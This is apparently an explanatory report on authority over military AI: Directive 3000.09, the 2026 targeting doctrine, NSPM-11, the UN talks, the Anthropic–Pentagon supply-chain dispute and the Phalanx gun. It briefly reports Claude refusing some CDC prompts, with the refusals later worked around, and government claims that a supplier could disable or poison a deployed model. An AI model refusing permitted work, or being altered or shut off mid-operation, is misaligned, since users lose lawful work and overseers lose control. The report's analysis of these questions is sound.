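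Blycha and colleagues point out that technical protocols can establish that an AI agent had permission to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for it or whether anyone validly granted the authority behind it. Records of human approval have the same limit. Even if a complete log proves that a user with valid credentials approved a strike at 10:41, an investigator would still have to find out from orders and regulations whether the officer who issued those credentials had the right to do so.

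## Written rules for military systems

The orders that would settle whether an officer had the right to approve a particular strike are usually secret, but the policies above them are often public. The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023. It replaced a version from November 2012, and Human Rights Watch (2023) observed that the changes were not radical. The directive sorts weapons into classes, sets conditions for how the armed forces design, test and use them, and requires approval from three of the Pentagon's most senior officials for some of them. It does not ban any kind of autonomous weapon.

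### The weapon classes

Under the directive, a *semi-autonomous weapon* is meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon* is an autonomous weapon whose operator can end an engagement before "unacceptable levels of damage occur".

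The missile battery that watched a road for rocket launchers could belong to any of these classes. It is semi-autonomous if an operator must approve each strike. The software may still find the launcher, track it, point it out, time the shot and guide the missile, as long as the operator controls the decision to select that target. With the ten-second veto, the battery is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, because it will fire if the operator does nothing.

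The commander's morning permission is a less obvious case. The directive defines a specific target group as a discrete set, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and not as a general class of targets or a particular model of tank. A battery acting on permission to attack any rocket launcher on the road until noon is therefore autonomous. Suppose instead that scouts had found three launchers at a farm overnight, and an operator had entered them as targets at six in the morning. The battery could destroy them at 10:40 with nobody watching and still be semi-autonomous, because a person had selected those particular vehicles, however long before the attack.

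The definition does not depend on how well the operator chose the targets. On a natural reading, an operator who confirms every recommendation within two seconds has selected the targets. A weapon's official class is therefore evidence of formal authority but little evidence of effective control.

Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch. The directive counts them as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximise the chance that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. Two identical missiles could therefore belong to different classes if only one crew uses such tactics. The missile itself need not be able to recognise the chosen target. If the operator chooses a launcher but a timber lorry drives into view first, the missile may hit the lorry. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours updating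 the definitions over replacing them, and identifies the lack of agreement about what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap.

The directive also explicitly excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, unexploded ordnance and mines. Mines would otherwise fit the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

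The directive's best-known clause requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's glossary doesn't define human judgment or what makes a level of it appropriate, though it does define "operator", "failure" and "state transition matrix".

The clause sets a design requirement. A battery meets it if it allows people to exercise judgment, whether or not anyone does so on a given day. Because the clause names commanders as well as operators, the judgment can also come early, when a commander chooses where and when the battery will operate. The clause does not require a person to approve each strike, though newspapers sometimes wrongly report that the directive requires a human in the loop.

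Other clauses specify part of what the phrase requires. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand and must show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. They must give feedback on the system's status and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The technology and its data sources must be transparent to the relevant staff, who must also be able to audit them. The armed services have to certify that operators have trained in what the system can do and in how to exercise judgment over force.

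These clauses cover information, competence and technical means, three of the four things that effective control requires. They cover the fourth, time, much less. The directive sets no minimum number of seconds for a decision and no maximum number of cases per shift. A reviewing official could decide that a heavy workload made the level of judgment inappropriate, but the text does not require the official to do so. Human Rights Watch called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns about these weapons.

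### Limits of time and area

An autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must be able to complete its engagements within a timeframe, a geographic area, and other relevant limits, such as environmental conditions, "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing.

The commander has limited the battery to the marked stretch of road and to the time before noon. If the battery starts tracking a launcher at 11:59 and the launcher leaves the stretch, the battery has to stop or ask for permission to continue. If the enemy is jamming the link, the battery can't ask, so it has to stop.

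However, the directive gives no figures for either limit. A commander who intended to let the battery hunt launchers across a whole province for a month would also be setting a timeframe and an area. The ICRC's proposed limits are meant to protect civilians, whereas this clause requires the machine to follow the commander's intentions, so how well it protects civilians depends on her. The commander must still obey the law of war, which could make the month-long hunt unlawful for other reasons.

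The directive defines an *unintended engagement* as a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, including unacceptable levels of collateral damage. Destroying the timber lorry would be one. Designers must reduce the probability and consequences of such events to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the glossary adds that this does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging. The policy therefore allows some rate of unintended engagements and leaves that rate to the people who test and approve each weapon.

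### Two senior reviews

Autonomous weapons that are not exempt need two approvals from senior officials. The reviewers differ slightly between the two stages, and at the second they require proof of things that only had to be planned at the first.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
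| Human judgment | The design includes what people need in order to exercise it | Tests or demonstrations have shown that controls, doctrine and training allow it |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions | Tests have assessed the weapon under such conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Law | A preliminary legal review | A completed legal review |

At the first review, the officials must also verify that the weapon's design and planned use account for risks to non-targets. At the second, they must check that monitoring is in place to detect changes in surroundings, data or use that could lead to failures. A working group of policy, engineering, testing, legal and military staff supports the officials.

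For major programmes, formal development begins at "Milestone B", a point in the Pentagon's purchasing process. According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, who helped run the policy at the Pentagon, said a programme needs the first review before it can leave the science and technology stage. Laboratories can therefore build and test autonomous weapons without any of the three signatures. Prototypes still need the second review before fielding, which the directive defines as placing a weapon into operational use, however it was bought.

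An approved weapon needs two new reviews if a new version differs substantially in its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures, so that the earlier approval no longer covers it. For software that changes often, the need for new reviews depends largely on how officials interpret "substantially". If engineers retrain the battery's classifier on images of a new launcher, one official may see a routine update and another a new target set. The directive sets no numerical threshold, although it requires further testing after changes.

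In cases of urgent military need, any of the four senior officials who take part in the reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive them. Breaking Defense pointed out that the deputy can waive one review or both. The directive doesn't define urgent need or require anyone to announce a waiver.

### The four exemptions

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior reviews. They must still go through ordinary purchasing procedures, testing and legal review, and their designs must allow appropriate human judgment.

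Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously. The battery in the road example therefore needs both reviews if its software includes the ten-second veto as a setting for operational use, even if crews plan to approve every strike by hand.

The second exemption covers local defence. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon may select and engage *materiel* targets, meaning equipment such as incoming missiles, to intercept attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle. It must be defending an installation with personnel or a platform with people on board, such as a ship. The weapon may be part of a network and located away from the base it protects. The case for the exemption is that the defenders may have only seconds to respond, the weapon's target is a machine, and people will die if the weapon waits.

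The third exemption is for operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again against materiel targets. The text does not repeat the requirement that the attack be time-critical or overwhelming in number. Read literally, it therefore exempts weapons guarding uncrewed vessels slightly more broadly than those guarding crewed ones, even though no lives aboard are at stake. The requirement may have been meant to apply here too.

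The last exemption is for autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel targets. Jamming a drone's radio would probably qualify. This is the only exemption for autonomous weapons that doesn't require a supervising operator.

All three of the directive's exemptions for autonomous weapons cover only materiel targets, so an autonomous weapon that selects people as targets needs the senior officials' approval. The ICRC's proposal would ban such weapons.

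The exemptions depend on intended use as well as on the machine. If the battery runs with a ten-second veto to shoot down rockets falling on its own base, that is local defence and needs no senior review. If its crew aimed it at the road and let it attack passing launchers in the same mode, the exemption would not cover that use. The directive makes combatant commanders, the officers who run US operations in a region or field, responsible for preventing such a shift unless they have specific approval. Before development and again before fielding, officials must also document why they consider a weapon exempt.

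### Approving a weapon and authorising an attack

The three officials who sign off on a weapon authorize the armed forces to build or field it. People in the military chain of command decide, perhaps years later, where and when to use it and which launcher to fire it from.

A separate paragraph of the directive covers anyone who would "authorize the use of, direct the use of, or operate" these weapons. They must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. The orders and rules of engagement, not this paragraph, specify which rank may authorise an attack.

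A weapon can therefore have every approval and still be illegal to fire on a particular day, for example because a school bus is beside the target. Conversely, a properly authorised officer can lawfully launch a semi-autonomous missile, which needs no signature from the three officials. The Pentagon's approval of an autonomous weapon does not establish who may order it to attack.

The distinction matters even more for software that only informs. The directive does not apply to "systems that are not weapon systems". It does cover functions within a weapon that find and rank targets, since its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon mentions acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets and cueing them to operators. But a classifier that does the same work on a headquarters computer, producing a list that staff read before they send aircraft, would normally fall outside the directive.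 No under secretary would then have to review it under the directive, and the clauses about understandable controls and trained operators would not apply. The aircraft's missiles may be covered, but a review of them would not examine how the classifier produced the list.

The boundary is debatable because the directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from a separate military dictionary, and an official could regard tightly connected software as part of the weapon. Even where the directive doesn't apply, the law of war applies to any attack, whatever the staff consulted beforehand, and the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI cover military AI generally. Still, a targeting program that produces hundreds of recommendations a day may influence far more attacks than an experimental autonomous missile and face much less scrutiny under the directive.

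### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The US military's joint targeting doctrine, which sets out official procedures for deciding what to fire at, is more relevant to that kind of software. The Pentagon approved a revision in April 2026 without announcing it. The revision is unclassified but unpublished, and the only public edition dates from 2018. Bloomberg reporters reviewed the new text, and NDTV carried their account in June.

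According to that account, a new chapter on the future of targeting describes current systems as "human in the loop", "in which a human initiates actions". It predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of future war and adversaries' progress may require US forces to adopt completely autonomous systems.

"Initiates actions" covers both software that sends a drone to take a second look at a suspicious vehicle and software that launches a missile. "Monitoring" is just as broad, because a person may watch a screen with or without a working abort command. If the action is a strike, the arrangement is the ten-second veto when the monitor can stop it, and closer to the commander's morning permission when the monitor can only watch.

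The doctrine's appendix on automation keeps commanders responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" in their area of operations, whatever tools they use, and for following the law of war and the rules of engagement. It also warns that automation does not replace human thinking. Elsewhere the doctrine calls for caution about relying too heavily on AI output and for unambiguous ethical guidelines, which it does not supply.

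The chapter is about the future, so it is weak evidence of present practice, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The chapter also doesn't authorize any weapon. A missile that initiated its own attacks under human monitoring would be an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09 and would need both senior reviews unless it qualified for an exemption. The revision does show that the Joint Staff, which prepares such doctrine, expects software to take over starting some military actions while commanders remain responsible, so commanders would answer for a growing number of actions they did not start.

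### NSPM-11 and the overdue update

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026. It mainly aims to speed up the adoption of AI in national security, partly through terms that stop suppliers from disabling or restricting systems. It also defines the *chain of command*, which bears directly on authority over force, as "the properly designated succession of individuals" through which authority, direction and control pass in order to accomplish a lawful objective.

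Because the definition refers to individuals, a program cannot be a link in the chain, and a contractor's engineer can be one only if properly designated. The word "lawful" keeps the chain from justifying a crime. But the definition doesn't specify which individual must decide on a strike or how close to the attack they must decide, so both the operator with the veto and the commander who acted at six in the morning fit it.

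The memorandum also makes commanders and agency heads accountable "at every level of command". According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, this places accountability for AI within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. The obligations listed in the clause concern only free speech, ideological bias, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. The clause does not directly settle who answers for a mistaken missile strike, which remains a matter for military law and orders.

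NSPM-11 gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary) 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, with a review every year after that. The update is supposed to ensure that the AI systems the forces adopt "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The order does not specify which clauses should change, and it neither protects nor removes the phrase about human judgment.

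A week later, Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks that a rapid revision would pose to US troops, allies and partners (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the department would reduce those risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment over force. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described a relatively obscure policy document that had become central to an argument in Washington.

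The deadline fell on 3 September 2026. A copy of the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Directives*, from 13 August still showed the January 2023 version. Searches of news and the web on 4 December 2026 found no updated text, so the 2023 version is the latest one in public view. An unpublished update may exist, because NSPM-11 requires the secretary to issue one but not to publish it, and separately provides for a classified annex.

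### Proposals in Congress

Several members of Congress have tried to write human responsibility into law, which would be harder to undo than a directive. One attempt is the House bill on "human command responsibility", and another is the human-responsibility provision that Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona added to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. Such a provision has no legal force until both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it.

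The contents of the final bill for the 2027 fiscal year were still undecided in October, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) was still tracking the bill on 17 November. Democrats won both chambers in that month's elections and will take over the committees when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced.

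The debate over the bill also involves "authorities" in the plural, which are mostly powers to buy equipment and manage people rather than authority over force. The Senate committee's text would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget line, career fields and power to run operational tests. Hegseth has meanwhile announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that its planners intend to reach a first operating capability by 1 October 2027 and to consult Congress about "service-like authorities". If Congress does not legislate, the secretary can delegate the authorities he already has, according to the planners' memo. These authorities would not by themselves give anyone the right to order a strike, and a new combatant command would be subject to Directive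 3000.09 like the existing ones.

### British policy

In its June 2022 policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the UK Ministry of Defence did not rule out AI in weapons but required "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. The ministry said people could provide this involvement by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand.

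The second way is advance authorisation, so the British policy, like the American one, can accommodate the commander at the road. Both make the amount of human input depend on the circumstances. The British term "involvement" is arguably weaker, since someone can be involved in an attack without having judged whether it was justified, but it applies to the weapon in use, while the American clause is about what the design allows. The British statement dates from 2022, so it is weaker evidence of the British position in late 2026.

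### The UN talks

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Supporters of one hoped that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva in November 2026, would open formal negotiations. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it do so. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries favoured binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

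The compromise gives a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument. A News reported that the group may also recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The Swiss president of the conference described this as an agreement to start developing an international instrument. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) sounds more cautious, referring to work towards a possible accord and pointing out that the decision creates no new restrictions.

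Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and pointed to a resolution calling for negotiations, which 163 states had supported a month earlier in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly. Procedure explains much of the difference between that vote and the Geneva result, since the General Assembly can adopt a resolution over a minority's objections, while the CCW requires consensus. However, the Assembly's resolutions do not bind states on such matters, and a treaty without the main military powers would not restrict the forces building many of these weapons.

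The 2025 draft would not settle every question about authority even if states adopted it. Its phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", is stronger than the American and British ones because it includes control. But "context-appropriate" leaves each state to decide how much control an attack needs, and the accounts of the Geneva decision do not mention any agreement on who must exercise it. International law usually leaves the choice of officer to the state. A binding protocol could forbid certain weapons or limit their hours and area of operation, but each army would still have to write its own orders about who may use the weapons it permitted.

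### What rules can establish

Suppose a US battery in veto mode has just destroyed the timber lorry. An investigator can work out much of what should have happened from the public rules. Two sets of senior officials should have approved the weapon, unless the deputy secretary granted a waiver. The operator should have had training and a screen that showed what the battery was about to do. Someone in the chain of command should have authorised its use on that road under the rules of engagement. If any of these requirements was not met, someone broke a rule.

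The public rules don't show who switched on the veto mode, whether that person had permission, or whether the operator was looking at the screen. An investigator would need the order, the system's log and the duty roster to find out. The earlier steps are also hard to check from outside. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon was keeping quiet about its reviews of lethal autonomous weapons nine months after the directive took effect. Without a public record, an outsider cannot tell whether a weapon passed its reviews, received a waiver, or was never reviewed because officials classed it as exempt.

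KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO surveyed ten officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, including tools that identify targets automatically. It compared the projects with a 2021 memo that set out six tenets for responsible AI, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Most teams had taken at least first steps to follow the memo. However, four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The Pentagon office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

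The survey covers ten of more than 300 projects, some of them at an early stage. It concerns a memo, which GAO's Alissa Czyz distinguished from a binding department instruction, and it does not measure compliance with Directive 3000.09. Still, it is a reason to ask for records before assuming that a written safeguard was in place when a weapon fired.

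## Supplier terms and government contracts

Military rules divide responsibility for a weapon among officials, commanders and operators, who all work for the government. The company that trained the weapon's software is usually outside the government, but it has some influence over what the armed forces can do because it decides what to build and on what terms to sell it.

Suppose a company supplies the model that recommends which rocket launchers the missile battery should strike. The company could train the model never to send a firing command, and the army would then have to write its own program for that step or leave it to an operator. Or the company could supply a model that can fire the missile, but forbid that use in the contract. An army engineer could then connect the model to the battery in an afternoon, and it would work. The army would have breached the contract, and the company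 might sue or stop selling to it. But the commander would still have had the right to authorise the strike, and the strike might comply with the law of war.

A company that sells software to an army has no right to order or refuse a strike, because the sale does not place its staff in the chain of command. But if the army depends on that one supplier, a missing function or a use the supplier forbids may rule out an attack its commanders want. In 2026 the US government accused Anthropic, an American AI company, of seeking this kind of power.

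### Anthropic's two restrictions

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's large language model, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a mostly undisputed account of what followed. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security users. Its usage policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

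That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December until March.

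Amodei's argument about weapons was mainly about reliability. A language model can produce answers its trainers did not intend, and the danger grows when it acts with little supervision. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. In a January email, he said the limits were based on the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and added that he was not second-guessing how the department ran its operations.

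His argument about surveillance was partly that the law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". An objection based on values would remain even if better models eventually resolved the one about reliability.

### The government's response

On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions.

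Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military and barred defence contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, writing that "we are very close here".

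In his memorandum supporting the designation, Michael claimed that Anthropic had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain", which would have given the company a share in the authority over force. He later said he meant that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of Anthropic's two restrictions. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over the decision chain beyond its usage policies.

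Granting an exception by telephone is still a hard case. Anthropic would have been permitting the use of Claude, not the attack itself, and without exceptions that use would have been forbidden. But if a commander had four minutes to act and no substitute for Claude, the person who answered the phone at Anthropic would in practice have decided whether the attack took place.

Michael also mentioned an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The government's record doesn't show what worried the executive, and Michael didn't identify any attempt to stop the use. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

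The other main risk raised in the memorandum was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. It also cannot see what users type. A monitoring program in Claude Gov assigns risk scores to prompts, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the program cannot intervene. Government lawyers later argued instead that a future version might arrive "poisoned". The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before deploying it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

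### Two courts and two statutes

The government had relied on two laws, which the courts reviewed separately. One lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems because an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. The California court ruled on 27 August that this law covers covert acts, and that a company which openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary. It also held that the government had punished Anthropic for public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it due process. The judge stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

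The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, is broader. The D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under this act, and on 25 September upheld it by two votes to one. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes the April order. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* reports that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant.

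The two courts focused on different powers of the supplier. In California, the restrictions in dispute were "purely contractual", and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The majority in Washington was concerned with functions that Anthropic withholds through training. Claude has limits of both kinds. In 2025, for example, the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A contract clause alone would not have stopped the agency's staff from getting an answer. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to get around the refusals.

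The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. The majority in Washington found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not because of Anthropic's public statements. Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the meaning of the act, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive conduct. Otherwise, she argued, the government could designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions the government disliked. According to National Law Review, the ruling could even reach a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying.

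The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but the ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

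### Who should set the limits

The government's case starts from democratic authority. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected Anthropic. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Thayer (2026) complained in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, published by the Trump-aligned think tank America First Policy Institute, that an essential supplier creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

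This concern is strongest where forces depend on a product. Both Trump and Hegseth allowed six months to replace Claude, which suggests that the Pentagon could not easily have dropped it immediately. A commander can't renegotiate a contract while launchers are moving along the road. She also may not know whether the company would count the permission she gave that morning as "autonomous warfare".

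Anthropic argues that a manufacturer may know which uses its product fails at and may decline to sell it for those uses. A company that guarantees a missile fuse only down to −20°C is not commanding anyone. A promise to use software lawfully also doesn't make it reliable. The battery's owners could intend to obey the law of war and still have a classifier that mistakes timber lorries for launchers.

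However, the Pentagon also had relevant knowledge. It tests Claude on prompts that resemble its real tasks, while Anthropic cannot see how the armed forces use the model. Anthropic probably knows more about how Claude fails in general, and the Pentagon knows more about the job it wants done. A sound judgement about a particular weapon would need both kinds of knowledge.

Opponents of the designation also worry about its effect on other companies. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the ruling would expose American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines and Susan Rice, argued in a brief that companies will hesitate to build safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security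 Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

The two principles can be reconciled more easily than the dispute between the parties. The government can decide when to use force without being entitled to every product it wants, and a company can refuse to sell without gaining a say in operations. Amodei accepted that the government decides when to use force, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The judge in California accepted that the Pentagon could switch.

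"Veto power" still partly describes Anthropic's terms. They gave the company no say over individual strikes, but they limited how a commander could use Claude. The court's order does not define "lethal autonomous warfare." If it means roughly what the Pentagon means by autonomous weapons, an operator who approves each strike could use Claude. The terms would rule out the ten-second veto and the commander's morning permission, even if senior officials had approved the weapon under Directive 3000.09.

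### Lawful use and OpenAI's deal

A contract can limit what software does, restrict how the buyer uses it, or repeat rules that already exist. The table compares the two disputed terms with three invented ones.

| Term | Effect on the software | Effect on who may order a strike |
|---|---|---|
| The model will refuse to select targets (invented) | Removes a function | None |
| No lethal autonomous warfare (Anthropic) | None | None, but rules out some supervision arrangements |
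| Any lawful use (Hegseth) | None | None; refers back to the law |
| All use must follow Directive 3000.09 (invented) | None | None; refers back to a policy the Pentagon can rewrite |
| Only a colonel may act on the output (invented) | None | Assigns authority |

Hegseth's clause adds no limits beyond those already in law. It is unclear whether "lawful" covers internal policy such as Directive 3000.09. If it doesn't, a use could breach the directive without breaching the contract.

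OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater". This is a competitor's opinion, and the California court did not reproduce OpenAI's terms. The term "safety layer" suggests a technical limit on functions, but it doesn't establish who can switch the layer off, whether it blocks anything that existing policy would have allowed, or which officer must approve a strike. Hegseth wanted his clause in every AI contract, so OpenAI's presumably contains it, but his instruction to officials doesn't prove what the company signed.

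### NSPM-11's clauses on suppliers

The White House's June memorandum, NSPM-11, applies the government's position to purchasing more generally. Section 2(c) covers suppliers that disable systems, and section 3(b) covers ending contracts.

A rule against disabling systems would have changed little for Claude, which Anthropic could not shut down after delivery. It would matter more for a model that runs on the supplier's servers, because the supplier could cut off access during an operation. Such a rule also doesn't by itself require a company to build a function it never offered. If the battery's supplier had trained its model not to send firing commands, the army would have to negotiate for a different model or buy one elsewhere.

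Because the Pentagon can end a contract, a company that wants to keep the sale has a reason to drop its use restrictions. If the contract ended, the commander at the road would lose the software that finds launchers. She would still have the same authority to attack them, but would need another way to find them.

### What the contracts reveal

Contracts are good evidence of what a supplier and an army promised each other. Some of the bargaining is also public, because the government filed its emails with Amodei, including draft clauses, on the open docket in the lawsuit. But drafts show only what each side was prepared to offer at the time.

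Anthropic's terms are poor evidence of what happened afterwards. Anthropic has no direct view of the Pentagon's use of Claude, so it could not have checked whether the forces kept to its two restrictions. The court's order does not name the operation that the Anthropic executive asked about, describe what Claude did in it, or identify who read the output or which officer could act on it. An outsider could use the terms to judge whether a known use of Claude broke a promise, but not to find out who had authorised the force.

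## Published descriptions of military systems in use

Outsiders learn what a system does in service, and who acts on it, mostly from the companies that sell it, the forces that use it, and soldiers or officials who speak anonymously to reporters.

A manufacturer's brochure is decent evidence that a function exists, because the company knows what its product can do and would lose customers by claiming a function it lacks. The brochure is poor evidence of how often the function fails, since the company is trying to win orders, and it can't establish who may use the function, since the buyer decides that. Official statements are the best public evidence of formal authority, because an army can state its own rules, but they are weaker evidence that anyone follows those rules. Anonymous witnesses are often the only people who will describe what happens in practice, such as how long an officer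 looks at a screen. But readers can't check where a witness served or what the witness wants, and a few people from one office can't establish what happened in the others.

### Phalanx and other ship defence guns

The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that US warships have carried since 1980 to shoot down missiles that have got past their other defences. At its fastest rate, it would empty its magazine of 1,550 rounds in 21 seconds. According to the U.S. Navy's fact file *MK 15*, the gun automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages anti-ship missiles and fast aircraft, then checks whether it has destroyed them. General Dynamics (2024), which makes the gun for the prime contractor Raytheon, advertises these functions as "completely autonomous".

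Crews can run the Phalanx in two main modes. In manual mode, the computer identifies a threat and displays a recommendation to fire, and an operator fires the gun. In automatic mode, the computer chooses the threat and fires, although an operator can override it and break off the engagement. Whoever orders automatic mode therefore authorises shots at targets that nobody has seen yet. FAS's *Battle Group Operations*, a set of general notes on naval weapons, describes postures in which no weapon can fire until operators change the mode. If the same holds for the Phalanx, the crew has to switch it on deliberately.

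The argument for giving permission this early is that the target is a machine and the crew has only seconds to act. The US directive's exemption for local defence rests on the same argument. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last three kilometres in ten seconds. NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains US Navy ships, describes such guns as designed to respond faster than people can.

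That argument is weaker for targets with people in them. The Navy's list already includes fast aircraft, and General Dynamics adds helicopters and small speedboats. For these later additions, *Last line of defense*, published by Raytheon's parent company RTX, mentions control stations where operators can identify a target visually before engagement. RTX doesn't state whether they must do so, or whether a crew may leave the gun in automatic mode against a boat.

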